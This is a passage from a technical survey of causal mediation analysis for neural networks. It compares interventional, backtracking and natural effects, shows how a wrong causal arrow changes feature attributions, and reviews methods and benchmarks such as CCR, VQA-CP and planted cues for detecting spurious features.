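Both altered inputs become class A, as a researcher would hope, but in case 1 the change happens through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues write that the intervention changes the class only through this hidden route. That is true of case 1 but not of case 2, where unit 1 is active, as it is for some members of class A.

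Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues constructed an example in 2023, and a reply led by Zhengxuan Wu disputed that such cases are common. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off again shows which interventions depended on them.

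Distance from the natural states was a poor warning sign. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two distance measures were used to separate the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway from the other successes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones.

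Liu and Chen propose a different check, which forces each later unit back into the range it has in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range but their combination was unusual.

Optimization makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction inside a layer to alter. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways that push units out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through those pathways. A learned reference value, such as the constant in CF-VQA, might also exploit unnatural states, though Liu and Chen didn't test this.

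In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task relied on such activity when DAS could not use the direction that normally carries the answer. These results favor the reply's view that the problem is rare, but the check misses nearly all misleading successes when units stay in range. It caught 80% to 94% of them when the planted pathways pushed units out of range, and at most 2.6% when they didn't.

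Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from an unnatural state depends on the claim a researcher makes. CF-VQA and the scene graph method use mixed states to correct an answer, and accuracy on shifted data tests that correction directly, even if the state is unnatural. If a researcher reports the same effect as a description of how the network normally works, the state needs to be realistic.

### Interventional effects

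Interventional effects replace a person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from a group. In the drug example, each treated patient would get the aspirin dose of a randomly chosen untreated patient. A trial could do this, so the estimate doesn't need cross-world independence. With the two kinds of patients described earlier, the interventional direct effect is 50 points in both cases. This is correct for randomly assigned aspirin, but the NDE could still be either 100 points or zero.

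The approach also works with several mediators. The effect through mediator j is

IE_j = average of [Y(x, M_j(x), other mediators at x*) − Y(x, M_j(x*), other mediators at x*)]

and the total effect equals the direct effect, plus the IE_j of every mediator, plus a remainder for interactions among them. The analyst doesn't have to know which mediators affect which.

Rountree and colleagues use these effects in CCW-Net, a network that explains its outputs with concepts such as "climb" and "dive". It converts the last hidden layer of a trained network into one vector per concept and computes the output from those vectors alone, so the direct effect is zero by design. Training penalizes the network if absent concepts affect the output, if the present ones don't reproduce the right output, or if their contributions aren't additive. An optional penalty keeps a few of the present concepts from accounting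 for the whole effect.

Rountree and colleagues evaluate the result by measuring how much of the effect on the output passes through concepts present in the input. For the two control tasks, they compare similar inputs whose concepts differ. For the bird task, they switch off one concept at a time. The earlier designs are CW-Net for control and a concept bottleneck model for birds.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | Earlier design |
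|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car racing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept has a vector close to zero and contributes almost nothing. The mediation penalties add 6.4 points on aircraft control and 2.3 on car racing, but the car-racing gain is within the uncertainty of the estimates. The car-racing network imitates the original driver less closely than CW-Net does, with a mean squared error of 0.042 against 0.0015. Both could complete the task.

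Another problem is that the penalty on absent concepts can combine concepts that never occur together in a real input. For an input labeled "dive", training inserts an active "climb" vector beside the active "dive" vector and penalizes any change in the output. A network that simply added up its concepts could satisfy this requirement only if "climb" never had any effect. Rountree and colleagues also describe their work as the first to use mediation analysis as a training objective in deep networks, but Rao and colleagues had trained attention maps on an indirect effect five years earlier.

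### Backtracking effects

Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, proposes to leave every equation of the causal model as it is and change the background circumstances instead. In Peña's example, an employee starts working from home because of a change in circumstances, such as a difficult commute. The mediator is the time spent with colleagues, and the outcome is productivity. Write u for the employee's actual circumstances and u' for alternative ones, drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses. The backtracking direct effect is

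BDE = average of Y(u') − Y(u), over pairs with X(u) = 0, X(u') = 1 and M(u') = M(u)

The BDE compares working in the office with working from home while the time spent with colleagues stays the same. Both states follow from the model's equations, so neither is a mixture. But the new circumstances may also affect productivity directly, and the BDE's value depends on the chosen distribution. In Peña's numerical example, the NDE is 1, while the BDE is 0.65 with one distribution and 1.35 with another.

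Peña regards this dependence as useful because each distribution can represent a policy, such as a subsidy for home offices. The backtracking effects equal the natural effects under certain conditions, including that the overall distribution of circumstances stays the same and that the mediator has only two values.

A bank could apply the proposal, which isn't about neural networks, to input features by comparing applicants who have no degree with real applicants who have one and earn the same. The network would then receive only realistic inputs, though the applicants might differ in other ways. If income followed education exactly, as in M = x, no applicant with a degree would earn the same as one without, so the BDE would be undefined. The NDE would still be 1, but it would describe a combination of education and income that doesn't exist.

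### One wrong arrow

The loan network's score is x + 2m. Suppose education and income are measured in standard deviations and, in the data, income is 0.8 higher on average for each extra unit of education. Education is then also 0.8 higher on average for each extra unit of income, because both are on the same scale. The table gives the effects of a one-unit increase under four feature graphs that fit these data.

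| Feature graph | Education, direct | Education, indirect | Education, total | Income, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education raises income by 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Income raises education by 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| No arrow, only a hidden common cause such as family wealth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Education raises income by 0.3, and family wealth explains the rest | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2 |

Education has a larger total effect than income in only the first of these four graphs. If the arrow runs from income to education instead, income has nearly three times the effect of education. A designer who wants education to count only through its effect on income would give education a weight of 1.6 under the first graph and zero under the second.

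The direct effect stays at 1 because this network is additive. With an interaction, an error in the graph can also change the direct effect. In the model Y = x + 2m + 3xm with M = x, the natural direct effect of raising x from 0 to 1 is 1. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from x to m would hold m at its actual value of 1 and get a direct effect of 4.

Data often can't settle which graph is right. With only these two features, the PC algorithm in Causal SHAP would find a correlation in all four cases and report a link without a direction. Other features can help orient some arrows, but hidden causes can still make the result wrong. The algorithm also misses arrows when samples are small. With 50 applicants, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time.

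Published tests reveal little about how large these errors are in practice. Reddy and colleagues, who tested on car data, and Michiels and colleagues, who tested on synthetic data, both assumed the graph was correct, so neither test could show how much error a wrong arrow causes. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that attribution scores are causal only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

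### Allowing for hidden causes

Xu and colleagues try to recover hidden confounders from related information, such as economic status from an applicant's address and parental background. Their network learns separate representations of the factors shared by treatment and mediator, by treatment and outcome, and by mediator and outcome. The method does not need measurements of every confounder, but it assumes that the related information captures them. They test its accuracy on simulated data because the true effects in real data are unknown.

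A simpler precaution is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the loan example, if family wealth accounts for c of the 0.8 association, the total effect of education is 1 + 2(0.8 − c). This falls to 2, the effect of income, when c = 0.3. Education therefore has a larger total effect than income only if family wealth accounts for less than about 38% of the association.

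The bank can compare this threshold with factors it has measured. If adjusting for the parents' income lowers the association from 0.8 to 0.7, the remaining hidden causes would have to lower it by another 0.2, twice as much, to remove education's lead. Peña suggests a similar analysis for backtracking effects, in which the analyst computes them for every distribution they consider plausible and reports the smallest and largest values.

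This calculation varies the strength of a hidden cause but still assumes that education is a cause of income. The bank should also calculate the effects with income as the cause of education, unless it knows that the applicants finished their education before they earned that income.

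## Whether the effects tell a main cue from a spurious one

Even with the right causal graph and exact effects, the bank still has to decide whether its network should use education at all. An effect on the network's output shows only whether the network uses a feature. It doesn't show whether the feature causes the label in the world or whether the task permits using it, though the literature often merges these three questions.

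Suppose a car insurer's network predicts what a customer's claims will cost next year by adding up contributions from four inputs.

| Feature | Effect on the prediction | Causes accidents? | May the insurer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mileage | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| A claim last year | $100 | No | Yes |
| Driver's sex | $100 | Yes, through driving habits | No, if the law forbids it |
| Email provider | $100 | No | No |

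Careless driving causes both last year's claim and next year's accident. The claim doesn't cause the accident, but few people would object to an insurer counting the claim. The email provider predicts claims only because of how this company happened to collect its data. In the computation graph, all four features have a direct effect of $100 and a total effect of $100, so nobody could tell from the effects which to remove.

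### Meanings of "spurious"

Spurious features are usually defined in terms of causes. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it is predictive during model development but has no causal relation to the label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes spurious correlations as products of bias or artifacts in the dataset. Under either definition, a feature can be spurious whether or not a particular network uses it.

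In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "spurious" in nearly the opposite of its usual sense. They call a feature spurious if the network encodes it internally but it never influences the output. They colored the pictures in FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and varied how closely the color matched the label. They say color isn't spurious when it matches the label perfectly, though most other researchers would say that is when it becomes a spurious cue.

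Their method is still useful for finding spurious cues in the ordinary sense. Their centroids are vectors that sum the sensitivities of all the outputs to each input component. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the color from either the centroids or the network's internal activations. The probes could read the color from the activations even when it was random, but from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant to the task. The centroids are therefore better evidence that the network uses a cue. But summing sensitivities can hide an influence, because a color that raises one class score and lowers another by the same amount contributes zero to the sum.

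### The case for using effects

Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, look for suspect features by swapping their values and measuring how far the distribution of predictions moves. To estimate a feature's direct impact, they swap its two possible values and leave the other features unchanged. To estimate its total impact, they also change its mediators.

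This method finds features the designer hadn't thought to check, which is its main advantage over fairness tests that start from a list of sensitive features. But high mileage would change the insurer's predictions as much as sex does, so a large change isn't in itself evidence of bias. Openja and colleagues leave domain experts to judge whether it is bias, and one of their examples is an insurer that wants to charge men more because of their accident rates.

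Like CausalPrune's token scores, these distances lose the sign of an effect, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predictions.

*On Learning Necessary and Sufficient Causal Graphs* (Cai, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) measures a feature's effects on the outcome itself instead of on a network's prediction. It uses the average total effect and natural direct effect (NDE) of raising the feature by one unit. A spurious feature doesn't cause the outcome, so both effects should be zero.

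In a toy example from Cai and colleagues, new fathers buy diapers for the baby and beer to relieve stress. Diaper and beer purchases are therefore correlated, but buying diapers doesn't make anybody buy beer. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a model that predicts beer from both fatherhood and diapers. Because the two predictors are highly correlated, the fitted coefficients could be, for example, 0.4 for fatherhood and 0.6 for diapers. Diapers then have the larger direct effect, but fatherhood has the larger total effect, about 1, because its total effect includes the path through diapers. Cai and colleagues conclude that the total effect exposes diapers as spurious, while the direct effect may not.

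The example doesn't quite show that the effects distinguish a main cue from a spurious one. If diapers did account for 0.6 of the effect, the estimates would be the same, and diapers would be a genuine cause with a smaller total effect than fatherhood. A lower rank therefore doesn't show whether a feature is spurious or a mediator. More data would show this, because diaper purchases in the example's equations vary for reasons unrelated to fatherhood. A large enough sample would give coefficients of 1 for fatherhood and 0 for diapers, so both effects of diapers would be zero.

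The simulations are stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues generated data from known graphs in which many variables had no influence on the outcome, then tried to recover only the arrows leading to the outcome. They compared their method with NOTEARS, which estimates a graph of all the variables.

| Simulation | Method | Selected arrows that were wrong | Relevant arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variables, 1,000 samples | Total effects | 0% | 100% |
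| | Direct effects | 0% | 67% |
| | NOTEARS | 92% | 100% |
| 50 variables, 3,000 samples | Total effects | 2% | 93% |
| | Direct effects | 1% | 28% |
| | NOTEARS | 85% | 92% |

The comparison understates how well NOTEARS performs, because it counts a correct arrow between two irrelevant variables as an error. The gap between total and direct effects is more informative. An indirect cause has a direct effect of zero, like a spurious feature, and the direct version misses most of the relevant arrows in the larger graph. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds the data, and these simulations were linear.

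Even a perfect test for causes would reject some cues that a task depends on. For example, a rash doesn't cause measles, but a network that diagnoses measles should use a rash as evidence.

### "Titanic" and "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature. In a film review, "Titanic" may predict a positive label because famous films get good reviews, but replacing it with another title does not change the sentiment. The word "not" may predict a negative label. A network that relies on "not" alone will make mistakes, but so will one that ignores it, because "good" and "not good" mean opposite things.

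They define the difference with two probabilities. For a feature value x, a label y and the rest of the text c:

PN = P(label would differ from y without x | x present, label y, rest c)

PS = P(label would be y with x | x absent, label other than y, rest c)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. Averaging over texts gives each feature one PN and one PS. "Titanic" has a PN and a PS of about zero. According to Joshi and colleagues, "not" has a high PN and a low PS. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and admit that this makes almost every word spurious to some degree, because context can change its effect.

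A made-up world with four equally common reviews shows why this is awkward for average effects.

| Review | Label | Label after adding or removing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Positive | Negative |
| "Bad" | Negative | Positive |
| "Not good" | Negative | Positive |
| "Not bad" | Positive | Negative |

If a positive label scores 1 and a negative label scores 0, adding "not" changes the score by −1 for "good" and by +1 for "bad". Its average effect is therefore zero, the same as for "Titanic". A network that handles negation perfectly would also show an average effect of zero, while one that predicts a negative label whenever "not" appears would show an average of −0.5. The individual effects do distinguish "not" from "Titanic", but subtracting the effect of "not" from every prediction would make the network that handles negation perfectly worse.

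The example also shows a problem with the formula for PS. The only positive review without "not" is "good", and adding "not" makes it negative, so PS is 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is zero. Yet half of the reviews containing "not" are positive. The formula measures whether adding "not" turns a positive review negative, which is different from whether "not" is enough by itself to make a review negative. One of Joshi and colleagues' synthetic tasks has the same structure. Its label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears, but not both. They treat the presence of 2 as a necessary but spurious feature, although by their own definition its spuriousness is close to zero. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary words still holds, but their measure doesn't capture it well.

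### Experiments on irrelevant and necessary cues

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on MNLI, a dataset in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their irrelevant cue was "!!", which they planted in 25% of the examples, giving 90% of these the label "neutral". Their necessary cue was word overlap between the two sentences. High overlap often accompanies the label "entailment", but changing the shared words usually changes the label.

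They first balanced the labels so that neither cue predicted them, then trained the network RoBERTa-large on examples with or without the cue and tested it on the other group. Accuracy was about the same across groups for "!!". It varied a lot for word overlap, and was especially low when the network trained on high-overlap examples and had to recognize entailment between sentences with few words in common. Those examples require different knowledge, such as that the north of Canada is cold, so the network's accuracy still depends on overlap after the data are balanced.

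They also tried to erase each cue from the network's internal representation. Erasing "!!" made little difference to accuracy on the task, while erasing word overlap reduced it sharply. One would expect this if the network combines overlap with other evidence. Training on a balanced subsample made "!!" much harder to read from the representation; its score for ease of extraction fell from 47.6 to 10.2. The score for overlap stayed about the same, going from 3.5 to 3.6. Two other debiasing methods barely changed the score for "!!", so the result depends on the method as well as on the kind of cue.

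It is hard to test whether a network relies on a necessary cue. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the examples without entailment in HANS, a set of high-overlap sentences designed to be difficult, compared with 93.6% of high-overlap examples without entailment in MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score could mean that the network relies on overlap or that it can't process the grammar.

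### Training on necessity and sufficiency

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use these probabilities in a training method called CCR. Their features are the numbers in the classifier's last layer. They first train the network to make these numbers uncorrelated, then freeze everything except the final weights. For each feature, they compare the prediction with and without it, and add a loss term that rewards a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that the label would be right with the feature and wrong without it. They also give more weight to examples in groups that the network originally misclassified.

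Joshi and colleagues' definitions are based on changes in the true label, whereas CCR's are based on changes in the network's prediction, because deleting a number from the last layer can't change whether a comment is toxic. CCR's probabilities therefore measure the network's use of a feature, so a spurious feature that the network depends on would have a high PNS.

There is also a problem with the formula. PNS can't be computed directly, so Zhou and Zhu maximize a lower bound, which they give as

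P(right label with the feature) − P(wrong label without it)

The second term should be the probability of the right label without the feature. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 both with and without some feature. The printed bound is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the correct bound is 0. If the probability instead falls from 0.9 to 0.2 without the feature, the printed bound is 0.1 and the correct one is 0.7. Training on the printed formula would therefore push the network not to need any single feature. The correct formula also has a drawback, because the method multiplies the PNS of all the features together, which would push the network to need every feature, including the spurious ones.

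The version by Cai and colleagues, which uses observed frequencies, has the right sign, but its printed bound for a feature's overall importance omits the adjustment for common causes. Suppose half of all customers are new fathers, all new fathers buy beer, nobody else does, and 90% of new fathers buy diapers, compared with 10% of other customers. Beer is then 80 percentage points more common among people who buy diapers than among those who don't, so the bound gives diapers a PNS of at least 0.8, although the true value is 0. CCR avoids this particular problem because the engineer deletes the feature.

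CCR works fairly well, whatever the reason. Zhou and Zhu measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as contradictions without a negation word. The table compares CCR with ordinary training and with the better of two earlier methods that also don't need group labels. In the Yelp dataset, the planted cue is the author's style, and in the beer dataset, it is comments on a beer's aroma or appearance.

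| Dataset | Ordinary training | Better earlier method | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Yelp, planted style | 85.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| Beer, planted comments | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

Each CCR figure comes from a single run. On Yelp, the PNS term alone raised accuracy from 85.0 to 85.8, while making the features uncorrelated raised it to 86.6 without any causal term. Adding the PNS term to the other two parts of the method raised it from 87.0 to 88.7.

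On the beer data, Zhou and Zhu also checked the planted comments with SHAP. The average size of the comments' scores was about 0.0016 with ordinary training and 0.0002 with CCR. This suggests that the network relies less on the comments with CCR, but without the scores of the other words, it could also mean that all the scores shrank. JTT, an earlier method, gave the comments scores of 0.0025 to 0.0031, well above ordinary training, yet had the same worst-group accuracy of 90.0, so the scores and the accuracy don't always change together.

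### What VQA-CP measures

Researchers use accuracy on shifted data to judge whether a correction has removed a spurious cue. The main evidence for subtracting the question's direct effect comes from VQA-CP, but two papers from 2020 give reasons to doubt that this benchmark measures whether the cue is gone.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset was built. Its designers sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the questions of each type by answer, and assigned each group to training or test. As a result, the distribution of answers to each type is roughly inverted between the two. If 90% of the training answers to "Is there a ..." are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no", a network can score 90% on the test questions of this type by always answering "no", without using the images.

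Teney and colleagues object to three habits. Most methods exploit the inversion, deliberately or not. The benchmark has no official validation set, so many researchers tune their methods on the test set and may select whichever settings invert the answers best. To check that a method still works on ordinary data, they usually retrain it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is less to invert. The check therefore tests a different network from the one with the high score.

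To show how much these habits can matter, they built methods that are useless by design. One draws answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training. Another takes a standard network and rules out its top answer. A third pairs each question with a random image during training and penalizes the network for still giving the right answer. They report that such simple methods beat the state of the art on some question types.

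The random-image method is similar to CF-VQA but cruder. It uses a random image as the reference value, and training suppresses answers that the question supports without the real image. CF-VQA's uneven gains with SUM fusion partly fit the criticism, since inverting the usual answer helps much more on yes/no questions than on "other" questions.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether HINT and SCR improve accuracy for the reason their designers gave. Both methods train a network to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant regions, with random regions, and with random regions that changed on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, averaged over five runs. The uncorrected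 network scored 40.1.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made no significant difference. All versions reduced accuracy on the training set, from 84.0 to between 69.6 and 75.9. The researchers suspected that the versions worked because a network that fits the training data less closely forgets the usual answers. To test this, they added a loss term that pushes the score of every answer toward zero. Applying it to 1% of the data gave an accuracy of 48.9, less than a point below CF-VQA with HM on the same base network but almost 5 points below CF-VQA with SUM.

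The human cues made the networks more likely to respond most strongly to a relevant region, but this still happened for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such experiments hide the benefit of looking at the right region. Many test questions concern objects missing from the network's image features, so training cannot direct the network to them. The training cues are also noisy. On GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching objects by meaning gives an average of 2.6 relevant objects per question, while matching by location gives 5.4, so more than half of the objects matched by location are irrelevant. If the "relevant" cues were this noisy, it is less surprising that random ones worked equally well.

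The reply is a good defense of visual grounding as a goal, which Shrestha and colleagues share. But the VQA-CP scores still aren't good evidence that a method works as intended, because the random cues produced the full gain. CF-VQA needs a similar control, such as subtracting the question score of a different question of the same type. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from penalizing the usual answers to that type of question, regardless of what the particular question contributed.

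### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a cue themselves. They then know that it doesn't cause the label and that the task doesn't require it, so they only have to find out whether the network uses it. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), for example, adds colored squares to pictures of birds, red for one species and green for the other, without covering the parts that distinguish the two species.

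An effect can miss even a planted cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep but not to the test pictures. The network then mistook many test sheep for cows because they had no square. Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the important parts of a picture, can't show the square on these test pictures because it isn't there. Mediation analysis also misses the square if the reference is a picture without one, because x and x* are then identical and every effect of the square is zero. The researchers found the square by tracing the error back to the most influential training picture. A tester who already suspected the square could add it to the test picture and see whether "cow" changed to "sheep".

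A smaller effect isn't necessarily an improvement, either. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares methods that train a network to ignore features the designer has marked as spurious, and reports how sensitive each network is to changes in the spurious and core features. The last column gives the spurious sensitivity divided by the core sensitivity.

| Dataset | Training method | Spurious | Core | Ratio |
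|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | Ordinary | 497.44 | 332.3 | 1.50 |
| DecoyMNIST | R3 | 4.35 | 7.7 | 0.56 |
| DecoyMNIST | Cert-R4 | 0.93 | 39.4 | 0.02 |
| Plant | Ordinary | 4,011.40 | 4,410.9 | 0.91 |
| Plant | Cert-R4 | 89.38 | 97.8 | 0.91 |

On DecoyMNIST, Cert-R4 makes the network far less sensitive to the decoy and preserves more of its sensitivity to the digits than R3 does. On Plant, sensitivity to the spurious features falls by a factor of 45, but sensitivity to the core features falls just as much, which would be hidden if only the effect of the spurious cue were reported.

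For cues that nobody planted, *UNMASK* (2026) starts with examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose "not" predicts a negative review. The method takes positive reviews that contain "not", measures how often the classifier calls them negative, and compares that rate with the rate in a control group without the cue. If the classifier gets 30% of the first group wrong and 10% of the second, with 200 reviews in each, the difference is about five standard errors and "not" goes on to a counterfactual test.

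The screening uses the true labels, so unlike an effect on the output, it can find reliance that leads to mistakes. But positive reviews that contain "not" often have a double negative or a comparison, and the classifier may misclassify them just because they are harder. The counterfactual test is straightforward for "!!" because deleting it doesn't change the true label and so shouldn't change the prediction. Deleting "not" can reverse the true label, so someone has to read the edited review to know whether the prediction should have changed.
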